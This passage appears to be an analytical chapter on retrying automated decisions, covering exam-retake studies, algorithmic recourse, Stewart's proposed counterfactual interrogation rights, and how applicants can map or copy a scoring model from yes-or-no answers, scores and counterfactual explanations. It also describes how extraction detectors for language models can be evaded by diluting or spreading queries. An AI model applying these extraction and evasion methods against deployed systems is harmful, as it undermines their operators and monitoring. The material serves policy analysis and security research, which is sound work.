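Exam retakes are the best-studied human parallel. Many American university applicants take a standardized test, the SAT or the ACT, and can retake it. Some universities require applicants to report every score, while others let them choose which scores to report or count only the highest.

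*Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) compares the two policies in a mathematical model. Students are either High (the ones the college wants) or Low, and fewer than half are High. A test gives an A or a B, with a probability α, above one half, that a High student gets an A and the same probability that a Low student gets a B. Some students can afford only one test and others two, but both groups have the same share of High students.

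If students report only their highest score, anyone who gets a B will retake the test if they can. A High student's chance of showing an A rises from α to 1 − (1 − α)², and a Low student's chance rises from 1 − α to 1 − α². With α at 0.8, these chances rise from 80% to 96% and from 20% to 36%. The college cannot tell who took the test twice, so it accepts everyone with an A, provided High students are common enough for an A to be good evidence of ability. Students who can retake the test are therefore more likely to be accepted than equally able students who cannot.

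If students must report all their scores, the college in the model accepts everyone whose first score is an A, rejects everyone whose first score is a B, and ignores any second score. It does this without committing to the rule in advance, because a second score gives it no reason to change its decision. Suppose High and Low students with a B are equally likely to retake. A High student gets a B and then an A with probability (1 − α)α, and a Low student does so with probability α(1 − α). These probabilities are equal, so the two scores cancel out, and the college is left with its original estimate that the student is more likely to be Low than High. It therefore rejects the student. A student whose first score is an A gains nothing by retaking the test.

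The college also benefits from full reporting. Suppose α is 0.8, 40% of students are High, and half of each type can retake. About 68% of admitted students are High when students report only their highest score, compared with 73% when they report all scores. Under full reporting, the college admits slightly fewer High students (32% of all applicants instead of 35%), but it also admits fewer Low ones (12% instead of 17%). The college prefers this because, in the model, it loses as much from admitting a Low student as it gains from admitting a High one. If students can take more than two tests, full reporting may have more than one possible outcome, but every one is more accurate and more equal than what results from reporting only the highest score.

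Kannan and colleagues also cite figures suggesting that access is unequal in practice. Among White and Asian students, 49% retook the ACT, compared with 34% of Hispanic students. The rate was 62% for students with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree and 36% for those whose parents had not attended college.

The model leaves out learning and limited capacity, both of which matter in practice. In the model, students learn nothing between tests, so a second score is another noisy measurement of the same ability. The college also has room for everyone it wants to admit, so admitting one student after a retake never displaces another.

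### Limited places in Turkey

*Retaking in High Stakes Exams* (Krishna, Lychagin and Frisancho Robles, 2015) focuses on both learning and competition in Turkey's university entrance exam. The exam takes place once a year, and the students with the highest scores choose places first. Those who don't get a place can try again the next year without a penalty. In 2002, only about a third of students were taking the exam for the first time, and about 10% were on at least their fourth attempt. Unlike many American universities, the Turkish system uses a student's current score, even if an earlier one was higher.

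The researchers used data on 31,554 science students to estimate how much retaking cost them, how much they valued better places and how much they learned between attempts. Learning is hard to measure because weaker students are more likely to retake, which lowers retakers' average score even if each of them has improved. School grades helped to separate the two effects because they don't change after a student leaves school. Retakers' grades show who chose to retake, while their exam scores also reflect what they learned. On average, students gained between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations between attempts. The gain was largest for middle-income students and smallest for rich ones.

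The researchers then used the estimated model to predict what would happen if Turkey banned retakes. If the score needed for each place stayed the same, a ban would make every student worse off by removing their second chance. But the scores needed would fall, because fewer people would be competing and none of them would have had an extra year to prepare. In the model, the benefit of lower required scores outweighed the loss of a second chance, and expected welfare rose for all students.

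A noisier exam gives more people a reason to try again, and each extra attempt makes a place harder for others to get. In a simplified version of the model, with assumed numbers, quadrupling the variance of the luck in each score raised the average number of attempts from 1.19 to 1.48 and lowered average welfare from 0.32 to 0.29, on a scale where the best place is worth 1. Doubling the cost of a retake reduced the average to 1.03 attempts and slightly raised welfare, to 0.33.

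In another simulation, where retakes were much cheaper and students had a strong appetite for risk, banning retakes benefited the top 30% of students and hurt the majority. Attempts can also be nearly free in automated decisions, so the Turkish result is not a general argument for allowing only one.

The study's welfare estimates also leave out some benefits of retaking, such as the value of matching able students with demanding courses and the value of learning beyond its effect on placement. The estimated cost of a retake includes the effort students put in between attempts, and that effort might change under a different policy.

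### Closing the retake gap in the United States

Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020), in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, view retakes much more favorably. Only half of SAT takers retake the test, and the rate is lower among low-income students and underrepresented minorities. Because students who retake may differ from those who don't in ambition or family support, the researchers compared students who scored just below a multiple of 100 with students who scored just above it. The two groups have almost the same ability, but a quirk in how people read numbers makes the lower-scoring group noticeably more likely to retake. Later differences in their outcomes can therefore be attributed to the retake.

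Retaking the test substantially raised scores and made students more likely to enroll in a four-year college, particularly low-income and minority students. The researchers estimate that equal retake rates across groups could close up to 10% of the income gap and up to 7% of the racial gap in four-year enrollment among high school graduates.

The round-number comparison and the Turkish study disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Comparing students on either side of a round number shows how a retake affects one student while admission standards stay the same. If many more students retook the test and colleges had few spare places, standards could rise and some of the benefit would disappear. Krishna and colleagues make the same point about an earlier American study of the SAT, by Vigdor and Clotfelter in 2003, which assumed that colleges would not change their admission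 rules. Krishna and colleagues say their own model would have shown a ban to be harmful under that assumption. How much this weakens the enrollment estimates depends on how many four-year colleges have room to grow or admit more students, which probably varies a great deal.

The studies also treat access to retakes differently. *Best vs. All* takes unequal access as given and compares how much damage each reporting rule does, while Goodman and colleagues ask what would happen if access were equal. Equal access would make the highest-score policy fair in the model, but not accurate. If everyone in the example above could take two tests, only 64% of those admitted under that policy would be High, compared with 73% when only the first score counts.

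Low-income students sometimes retake more than richer ones. In the Turkish sample, they made up 29% of first-time takers but 41% of those on at least their fifth attempt, even though richer students tended to find retaking less of a burden. One likely reason is that low-income students started with lower scores and so were less likely to get a place they wanted. A limit on retakes could therefore affect different groups in the two countries.

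The other major difference is that students can learn between attempts. A student who scores higher after a year of study has changed, and the new score may be a fairer measure of what they know now. The borrower whose raise takes her across the boundary is in a similar position. Someone who resubmits an unchanged form has learned nothing between attempts, so the *Best vs. All* model is a better guide to reruns than either study of real students.

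Applicants also compete more for places in some automated decisions than in others. A lender with enough money can accept every applicant who scores 60 or more, so one person's lucky rerun does not directly push anyone else out. An employer that shortlists five CVs is closer to the Turkish exam. If one candidate submits ten times and the employer keeps the highest score, a better-qualified candidate who submitted once may lose a place.

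## Learning where the boundary lies

An applicant who changes her form each time she reapplies can learn from the lender's answers, because each one rules out some of the places where the boundary between approval and rejection could be. How quickly she learns depends mainly on whether the lender gives her a yes or no, a score, or an explanation.

### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose the lender goes back to its original formula, which always gives the same form the same score. The applicant doesn't know the formula, only that the income cut-off for someone with her $8,000 of debts is between $0 and $200,000. She submits a form with an income of $100,000, and the lender accepts it, so the cut-off is at most $100,000. She then keeps trying the middle of the remaining interval. The lender accepts $50,000, refuses $25,000, accepts $37,500, refuses $31,250, accepts $34,375, refuses $32,813 and accepts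 $33,594. After eight forms, she knows that the cut-off, which is actually $33,000, lies between the last two figures.

Each answer halves the interval, so narrowing it from a width *R* to a width *r* takes log<sub>2</sub>(*R*/*r*) answers, rounded up. Only ten more forms would locate the cut-off to within a dollar.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, apply the same kind of search to spam filters, which have many inputs, or *features*. They start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. They change the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the other message, and when the answer flips, the feature they changed last must matter. From a point just beside the boundary, they then measure how far each of the other features has to move to flip the answer again. A feature that needs only a small move has a large weight. This recovers a *linear*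 model, which adds up weighted features, like the lender's formula, and therefore has a straight boundary.

If the model is linear, an applicant can also infer some decisions without submitting a form. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) calculate everything that follows from a given set of results, even if nobody chose the queries for this purpose. For example, any form that lies on a straight line between two refused forms would also be refused, as would any form beyond the refused one on a straight line from an accepted form through a refused form.

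### Scores and explanations

A score reveals more than a yes or no, and three scores are enough for the applicant to work out the lender's whole formula. It contains three numbers she doesn't know: the starting score of 35, the weight on income and the weight on debts. Her own form, with an income of $30,000 and debts of $8,000, scores 57. Changing only the income to $31,000 raises the score to 58, so an extra $1,000 of income adds one point. Changing only the debts to $9,000 lowers the score to 56, so an extra $1,000 of debt subtracts one point. The starting score must then be 57 − 30 + 8 = 35.

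The same method works on logistic regression, a standard model in credit scoring, which turns a weighted sum of *d* features into a probability *p*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}} \quad\text{so}\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

Here *x* is the list of features, *w* the list of weights and β a constant. Each score gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitably different forms are enough to solve for them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this on models they had trained on public data. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. They also copied a model they had set up on Amazon's machine-learning service to predict income from census data. That cost 15 cents and took 1,485 queries, partly because they first had to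 find out how Amazon grouped the numbers.

These attacks used scores with many digits. If a lender rounds its scores, or uses probabilities in steps of 0.01 like Jev's, each equation is only approximate. An applicant can partly make up for this by testing larger changes, such as an extra $20,000 of income instead of $1,000.

Explanations can reveal even more. One common type, the gradient, lists how much a small change in each feature would move the score. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that for a linear model this list is the weights, so a single explanation reveals them all. The paper also proves that about *h* log *h* gradient queries recover a neural network with *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *h* units, whereas recovering it from ordinary answers would take at least on the order of *d* × *h* queries.

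A refused applicant is more likely to receive a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have been accepted with an income of $33,000". This gives her a point on the boundary, which she would otherwise have needed eight forms to find approximately. Otto and colleagues show that such an explanation can also reveal the rest of the boundary. Suppose the lender always names the nearest acceptable point in straight-line distance on the chart of income against debts, which for this applicant is an income of $31,500 and debts of $6,500. The shortest route to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so she can work out the boundary's slope from the suggested change and its position from the point itself. She needs only one explanation to do this, however many features the model has.

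If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the changes, the nearest point may differ from her form in only one feature, as in the $33,000 example. That explanation is easier to act on and reveals much less about the boundary. She would need up to *d* + 1 such explanations to recover all of it. Some lenders might add a safety margin so that a small later change doesn't undo the acceptance. This doubles the number of queries she may need, because she must pair each explanation with an ordinary query. All these results assume that the lender calculates the nearest point exactly, so they may not hold for a lender that rounds its advice to the nearest $1,000.

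Models with bends and corners take more work. The table gives some of the query counts.

| Model | What each answer contains | Queries | Match with the original | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Precise score | *d* + 1 (41 on average) | Identical on all tested inputs | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Logistic regression | Yes or no | 827 on average | Over 99% of tested inputs | Tramèr and colleagues |
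| Decision tree for German credit data | Label and confidence | 1,150, or 1,722 with every field filled in | Exact | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | Precise scores | 5,410 on average | Over 99.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Linear model | Nearest point in straight-line distance | 1 | Exact | Otto and colleagues |
| Linear model | Nearest point by added-up changes | Up to *d* + 1 | Exact | Otto and colleagues |

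Counterfactual explanations also reduce the work of copying these models. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) trained copies on the explanations as well as the decisions. One copy agreed with a census-income model about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries, according to *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) exactly reconstructed decision trees and models that combine many trees. It needed fewer queries than earlier methods, provided that each explanation was the best possible.

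### The nearest way across

Most applicants only want to find the easiest way for one particular person to get accepted, which usually takes far fewer queries than copying the lender's model.

In Lowd and Meek's definition of the problem, a spammer has an ideal sales pitch and wants the message closest to it that the filter lets through. If the filter is a linear model whose features can take any value, the closest such message differs from the ideal in only one feature, the one that shifts the filter's score most per unit of distance, so the spammer doesn't need exact weights for the others.

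The difference is greatest when each feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word can ever affect the answer is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is always fast. But they also give an efficient method for finding an acceptable message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from a message that gets through and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to curved boundaries, provided the region on one side has no dents, and again finds a small change that crosses the boundary without reconstructing it.

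Suppose a lender's linear model has 20 features and gives only yes-or-no answers. Searching along every feature, at eight queries each, would take about 160 queries. But an applicant can't change her age or the date of her first loan. If she can change only her income, her debts and the amount she asks for, she needs just three searches, or 24 queries, to find out how far she would have to move each one. If the lender gave scores instead, she could estimate all three effects with four queries, one for her original form and one for a variation in each feature.

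### Learning from noisy answers

Random variation makes all of this slower. Suppose the lender's scores vary as much as GPT-6 Luna's did on CVs, with a standard deviation of 4.11 points. In the halving search, the first few answers would nearly always be right, because $100,000 and $50,000 are far above the cut-off, but the last few would be close to random. An income exactly at the cut-off would pass 50% of the time and one $1,000 above it about 60% of the time, so to find the cut-off to within $1,000, she would have to tell these two probabilities apart.

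A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough idea of how many repeats this takes. If she submits the same form *n* times and the answers are independent, the chance that her observed acceptance rate exceeds the true pass probability by ε or more is at most

$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε at 0.1, this falls to 5% at *n* = 150. After 150 repeats, a form with a true pass probability of 0.5 would show a pass rate of 0.6 or more at most one time in 20. She would also want to avoid the opposite mistake, and keeping both risks at 5% takes roughly 270 repeats. Halving ε quadruples the number of repeats needed.

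If the lender shows scores, she can average them instead, which is much quicker. About 17 repeats would reduce the typical error of her average to one point. With Jev's spread of 0.50 points, a single score would be more precise than that. Averaging doesn't work if the lender returns a stored answer, because every repeat is then a copy of the first.

Noise also protects much better against someone mapping the rule than against someone who just wants a loan. If every form is a real application, a person with a 0.5 chance of passing each time would almost certainly get her loan long before she had submitted enough forms to estimate that chance.

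Systems can also add noise to their explanations, with mixed results. In their survey, Oksuz and colleagues describe one experiment in which small distortions of image explanations changed the accuracy of the copied models by less than one percentage point. In another, a more formal method of adding noise to counterfactual explanations made them little more useful for copying a model than no explanations at all. They also warn that an attacker may be able to combine repeated noisy explanations.

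### Spotting someone who is mapping the rule

A lender could also watch for suspicious series of forms. Recent work on this mostly concerns people who copy the abilities of language models, but the problem is similar because each query may look ordinary by itself. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) therefore judge queries in batches. Their software converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how far the whole batch differs from past ordinary traffic, and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than for almost any ordinary batch.

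With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector caught every batch that consisted entirely of extraction queries and raised false alarms on only 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% when the share was a twentieth. In a smaller test with batches of only 100 queries, it did much worse, catching 4.8% of batches when the attacker's share was a tenth and 1.2% when it was a twentieth.

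Older detectors did badly on text. One of them, PRADA, flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help identify attackers. The new detector does better, but it depends on clean records of past traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of those records, its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%.

An applicant who sends eight forms, or even 50, would be hard to catch this way. Fifty queries are 3.3% of a batch of 1,500, less than the smallest share Liu and colleagues tested. Grouping queries by applicant would avoid the dilution but leave very small batches. Oksuz and colleagues add that copying a model from a few counterfactual explanations can look like normal use, and that an attacker can spread the queries over several identities.

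### Would a limit of 50 queries prevent mapping?

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes that people who receive an adverse decision should be able to test the system with up to 50 modified inputs each. Stewart argues that this is too few to map the boundary. A typical system has 10 to 50 features, so 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs. Varying ten features one at a time would use up the 50 queries without showing how the features interact.

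The argument fails for a linear model that returns scores, and Stewart's interface returns scores. Each feature in such a model has the same effect everywhere, so the applicant doesn't need to cover much of the space, and there are no interactions to miss. With 20 features, 21 precise scores are enough to recover the weights, and 50 are enough for up to 49 features, which is almost all of Stewart's range. Stewart informally estimates that scores from commercial systems vary by two to five percentile points. Noise of that size would make small weights hard to estimate, but the applicant could still find the large ones by testing large changes.

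Stewart would mostly allow only variations that keep the meaning of the application, such as a different name or an hourly wage in place of an annual one. This restriction offers better protection than the number 50. A model that uses only properly standardised figures should give every such variation the same score, so the applicant would learn almost nothing about its weights. But Stewart also wants people to be able to check whether correcting a disputed debt would change the result, which requires changing a figure. The more figures people can change freely, the less protection the restriction offers.

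The query limit is more effective against models whose inputs interact. The German credit tree in the table has only 26 end points, yet copying it took over 1,000 queries, even with confidence values. One person with 50 queries would learn only part of it.

Several people working together could discover the whole boundary. Stewart rates pooled queries as a medium-to-high risk and relies on detecting patterns, such as 100 applicants sending identical sequences. But people who cooperate learn more by dividing up the queries, so they have no reason to send identical sequences. Seventeen applicants with 50 queries each would have 850, more than the average of 827 that Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a logistic model from yes-or-no answers. Thirty-five would have enough to copy the credit decision tree, even if they had to fill in every field.

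The limit also does little to prevent a purely local search, as Stewart's own worked example shows. Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She tries four changes. Moving her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, newer technical terms raise it to 0.69, and a different description of her experience raises it to 0.64. The fourth, a new name, leaves her below the threshold at 0.58. Stewart presents these results as evidence for an appeal, and they may be good evidence. But Maria has also learned three ways to cross the boundary, and she still has 46 queries left.

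Stewart's claim is strongest for models that process free text. The small neural networks in the table took thousands of queries, while Microsoft's decision model has nine billion parameters. Fifty answers in steps of 0.01 contain at most about as much information as 330 yes-or-no answers, far too little to reconstruct a model of that size. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature attacks on text or language-model interfaces, so this is a reasonable inference more than a tested result. The claim also depends on how the lender uses the model. If the model only answers three narrow questions and the lender combines the answers with its own linear formula, that formula may be as easy to work out as any other linear rule once an applicant can see or estimate the answers.

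Local search remains possible with text, as the experiment with optimised additions to Jev's inputs showed. An applicant could also do some of that searching where the lender can't count it. If she guesses which commercial model the lender uses, she can buy access to it and cheaply try a thousand versions of her letter. She wouldn't know the lender's exact questions or threshold, but she could find out which wordings the model tends to favour and save her 50 queries for the best ones.

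## When resubmission is legitimate recourse

Many people resubmit because they think the lender made a mistake or their circumstances have improved. They want a decision that fits the facts and have no interest in how the rule works. *Recourse* is a person's ability to change an unfavourable decision by correcting, adding to or changing the facts behind it.

### Recourse, explanation, contestation and appeal

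An explanation gives the applicant who scored 57 the lender's reason for refusing her, for instance that her debts were too high for her income. Recourse lets her act on the refusal, such as by sending payslips or paying off a loan, and then get a new decision. *Contestation* means challenging the decision as wrong, perhaps because the lender ignored her overtime pay. An appeal is a procedure in which someone with the power to reverse the decision hears such a challenge. A lender can offer any one of these without the others. For example, an applicant who learns that she was refused for being too young has an explanation but no recourse except waiting.

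Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one. An applicant who reapplies after a raise is using recourse, and one who argues about overtime is contesting the earlier decision. An applicant who corrects an error does both, because she claims that the first decision rested on a wrong figure and asks for a new decision based on the right one. If the lender treats her correction as a fresh application, she may get the loan but no compensation for the house she lost while she waited.

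Research on recourse grew out of a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which introduced counterfactual explanations. It treated the search for an explanation as an optimisation problem. If *x* is the applicant's current form, *f* the decision rule and *c* a measure of how big a change is, the explanation is the form *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{accept}$$

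The answer may be useless to her, since the smallest change might be to lower her age. In 2019, Ustun, Spangher and Liu therefore allowed changes only to features within a person's control. They defined recourse as the ability to obtain "a desired outcome from a fixed model", as quoted in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020). This definition assumes that the model stays the same, but real lenders update their models.

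In 2020, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano gave recourse a philosophical basis, defining it as a systematic process for reversing unfavourable decisions across a range of possible circumstances. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) calls this a "modally robust" good, meaning that a person must be able to reverse such decisions reliably, even if things had gone somewhat differently. As Huang and Grote explain the argument, people can plan their lives only if they understand how society makes decisions and can achieve their goals by more than accident. By this standard, an applicant who resubmits the same form and gets her loan by luck has not had recourse, because the form might fail tomorrow and she has no dependable way of getting the next loan.

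Huang and Grote also describe Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's (2022) view that recourse is valuable because it widens the range of things a person can actually do. A single piece of advice that would take ten years to follow adds little to that range, so the lender should offer several realistic routes. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* objects that recourse usually begins after the target has been set. Advice on how to qualify for a loan doesn't help an applicant decide whether she should want it.

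### Four premises for a right to try again

The case for letting people try again has four premises: the system makes mistakes, the applicant has information the system lacks, the mistakes matter to her, and further attempts correct more mistakes than they create.

A lender rarely finds out when it has wrongly refused someone. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose initial data contained no good borrowers from a group that made up 15% of the population. The model refused everyone in that group, so the lender got no new data about them, and retraining did not help. On the data the lender could see, the model had an 81% chance of ranking a good borrower above a bad one, about the same as a model that had started with representative data (80%). Across the whole population, its chance was 66%, compared with 76% for the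 other model.

However, the fact that a system makes mistakes is weak evidence that any particular refusal was wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, 760 of the 800 people refused on the first attempt were unqualified. The first premise therefore justifies checking refusals, but not presuming that they are wrong. It supports reruns only if the mistakes vary from run to run, and the group in the simulation would have got the same result however often it resubmitted the same forms.

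The second premise concerns what the applicant knows. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) describes someone who at first gives a lender only the required information because the rest is private, hard to gather or slow to collect. After a refusal, she supplies more. The lender can make this easier by telling her which item to send next. The paper's method chooses the item that adds most to the explanation relative to the burden of supplying it. In tests on seven datasets, it needed substantially fewer items than existing methods for about the same accuracy. A fact that seems irrelevant may start to matter once the lender knows another one, so a first refusal can mislead her about what would help.

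But the applicant chooses what to send, and is more likely to send a payslip from a good month than a record of a missed payment. New information helps only if the lender can check it and ask about what is missing. A rerun adds no new information, so the second premise doesn't support it. The premise gives some support to rewording an application if the first version was unclear.

The third premise, that mistakes matter to the applicant, is often true of credit. Chien and colleagues cite an estimate that about 26 million American consumers cannot get credit because they have no credit history, and cannot build a history without credit. But other people have a stake too. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, which also worsens the borrower's record, and if places are limited, one person's successful retry takes a place from someone else. High stakes also give a dishonest applicant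 as much reason to try again as an honest one. The premise therefore helps more in deciding how much care a system should take over refusals than in deciding which resubmissions it should accept.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. In the earlier example, a second round of reruns corrected 32 false refusals and created 38 false acceptances. Suppose the lender instead reconsidered only people who sent new documents. If 20 of the 40 wrongly refused applicants could prove the mistake, and 38 unqualified applicants sent forgeries but the lender caught nine in ten, it would correct 20 false refusals and create about four false acceptances. These numbers are invented, but requiring new documents generally improves results because qualified applicants can usually produce genuine evidence more easily than unqualified ones can produce convincing forgeries.

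The lender also has to pay for the reviews. Stewart expects demand to be manageable, because Americans have long had the right to dispute errors in their credit reports, and 200 million credit users file about 8 million disputes a year, a rate of 4%. That comparison may be too optimistic when software can prepare and send a second application in seconds.

The table applies three of the premises to the six kinds of resubmission. It leaves out the third, which supports all of them equally.

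| Resubmission | The system makes mistakes | The applicant has information it lacks | It corrects more mistakes than it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Support only if mistakes vary between runs | No support | Sometimes, for the first few attempts |
| Same facts, reworded | Support if the system misread the first version | Support if the first version was unclear | Depends on whether the new text is clearer or just more persuasive |
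| Error corrected or evidence added | Strong support | Strong support | Usually, if someone checks the evidence |
| Circumstances really changed | Not needed, since the first decision may have been right | Strong support | Usually, if the change affects the ability to repay |
| False facts | Little support, even if the refusal was wrong | No support | Rarely |
| Test queries | Support if they help to find a mistake | No support, because the information goes to the applicant | Only if a correction follows |

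Applicants have the strongest claim to a new decision when they correct an error, provide new evidence or their circumstances have really changed. They have a weaker claim when they submit test queries, which give the lender no true information about them. Stewart nevertheless argues that people should have a right to submit such queries as a way of contesting decisions.

### Testing a system in order to challenge it

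The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions, give their view and have a human intervene. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that automated credit scoring counts as such a decision. But as Stewart notes, the court did not address whether people may test the system, and people who have no way to find a mistake may have nothing to contest.

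An explanation may not reveal an error in the applicant's data. Suppose an applicant earns $33,000 and owes $8,000, which should give her a score of 60, but the lender has recorded her debts as $11,000. She scores 57 and receives the correct counterfactual explanation that the lender would have accepted her with an income of $36,000. She may spend a year trying to earn more without learning that the debt figure is wrong. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data and suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing.

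Stewart's 50-query proposal develops a similar idea in detail under the name *counterfactual interrogation rights*. Someone who receives an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to ask for access to a test interface. The interface would show the score, confidence interval and percentile rank for each altered application, but not the model's internal workings or training data. It would have to run the model version used in the original decision, and if the organisation had not kept that version, the applicant would have a legal presumption in their favour.

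Most people would not know what to test, so regulators would specify a standard set of changes that should make no difference, such as a different name or date format. Stewart estimates that 10 to 15 queries would cover characteristics like race, sex, age and disability, leaving the others for the applicant's own suspicions. Any of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

- A change turns a refusal into an acceptance, or the reverse.
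- A change moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- She is within 10 percentile points of the threshold, and a change moves her by more than 5.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with older workers.

None of these results would reverse the decision automatically. The organisation would have to justify the difference, and an independent adjudicator would decide whether the change should have been irrelevant and whether the justification was good enough.

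Maria, the 58-year-old engineer whose tests were described earlier, would have grounds for appeal under the first criterion because changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 took her over the threshold. If the employer could say only that the model had learned from historical data and that nobody knew why it behaved this way, Stewart would grant her relief.

Her other evidence is less convincing. Replacing "J2EE, SOAP" with the newer terms "Spring Boot, REST" also took her over the threshold. These are different technologies, so an employer might reasonably prefer people who know the newer ones. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which versions mean the same thing and leaves that to the adjudicator.

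Maria did not graduate in 2011, so giving that date on a real application would be a lie. Entering it on the test interface is acceptable because tests are kept separate from applications, so no job depends on the answer and nobody is deceived. She could still use what she learns in her next application.

Random variation alone could give an applicant close to the threshold grounds for appeal, because the third criterion starts just above the two to five percentile points that Stewart expects from noise, and the first has no minimum size. The interface could reduce this risk by running the original application several times before testing any changes. These reruns would add no information about the applicant, but they would show how much the system varies.

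Organisations could also cheat by making the test version treat everyone equally while the live version keeps discriminating. Stewart compares this to emissions-test fraud and proposes unannounced audits with unfamiliar changes.

### Evidence from 168 legal cases

To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as jobs, credit, housing, healthcare and criminal justice. Among the challenges that had ended, 101 of 109 (93%) succeeded where the challengers had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and 1 of 11 (9%) succeeded where they had none. Success included judgments, regulatory findings and settlements of at least $50,000. Detailed explanations did not seem to make up for a lack of evidence. In four cases, the organisation had explained its decision in detail but the challengers had no access to evidence,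 and all four challenges failed.

Stewart concedes that the gap almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Defendants who expect damaging evidence often settle. Judges may also order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong, so its strength could explain both the access and the success.

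Stewart's classification of the cases probably adds to the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system and as having none if their claims were only general, which puts stronger cases in the group with access. At least three of the failures without access were disputes between drivers and Uber or Lyft that ran into arbitration clauses, so more evidence might not have helped. Stewart classified every case alone, and the tables give slightly different counts of how many had ended.

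Even with full access, all six cases against online platforms failed, because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

None of this tests the proposed interface, because the challengers got their evidence by other means, such as court disclosure and regulatory investigations. Stewart instead defends the proposal on grounds of procedural fairness, arguing that a challenge should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the challenger could not get any. That argument does not depend on the 93% figure, but it also gives no reason to expect that people who now lack access to evidence would win nearly as often if they had it.

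### Must a system honour its own advice?

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it would have accepted her with an income of $33,000. A year later she earns that much and applies again, but the lender has since raised its threshold to 62, and her score of 60 is no longer enough. The explanation was true of the first decision, but she reasonably took it as advice about her next application.

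There is a good argument for holding the lender to its advice. She changed her life partly because of that advice, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's case for recourse depends on people being able to plan. But the lender may have raised its threshold because borrowers who scored 60 were defaulting, and lending to her on the old terms could hurt both her and the lender. One compromise is for the lender to apply the old rule for a fixed period, such as six months, to anyone who can document the recommended change. It would have to keep the old version of its model, which Stewart's proposal already requires.

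Advice can go out of date even if no one deliberately changes the policy. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that recommendations from the main existing methods, including methods that account for cause and effect, can become invalid over time.

The advice can also fail because scores vary between reruns. An applicant who does exactly enough to average 60 would still fail about half the time. If her scores varied as much as GPT-6 Luna's scores for CVs did, she would need to average about 67 to pass 95% of the time. Honest advice would then be to reach an income of about $40,000 instead of $33,000.

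### Limited places

When places are limited, the lender or employer cannot honour its advice to everyone. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* gives an example in which four people apply for two places and the lower successful score is 0.51. Both rejected candidates receive advice on how to reach 0.51, and both follow it. In the next round, they compete with two newcomers, one of whom scores higher and takes one of the two places, so one of the candidates who followed the advice is rejected again.

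*Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulated repeated applications over 50 rounds. The simulation started with 100 applicants, and each round offered 10 places and added 8 to 12 new applicants. Rejected applicants were told how to reach the last successful score and could act on that advice before the next round. The study measured *recourse reliability*, which is the share of people reaching that score who then got a place.

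Reliability was rarely high for long. In the version where people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing, it fell close to zero when the advice was fairly easy to act on and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. The threshold hardly moved in these simulations, but reliability fell because many people had reached exactly the same score and were competing for the same few places. In versions where people could overshoot or undershoot the target, reliability fluctuated widely. When the threshold fell, the advice remained valid, but some people had worked harder than they needed to.

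These results come from artificial applicants with two randomly generated features, so the percentages should not be applied to a real university or employer. The underlying arithmetic applies more widely. If 25 people reach last year's standard and there are 10 places, at least 15 will not get one. Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling people how likely they are to succeed instead of promising success, for example that those who make a certain change by a certain date have a 40% chance.

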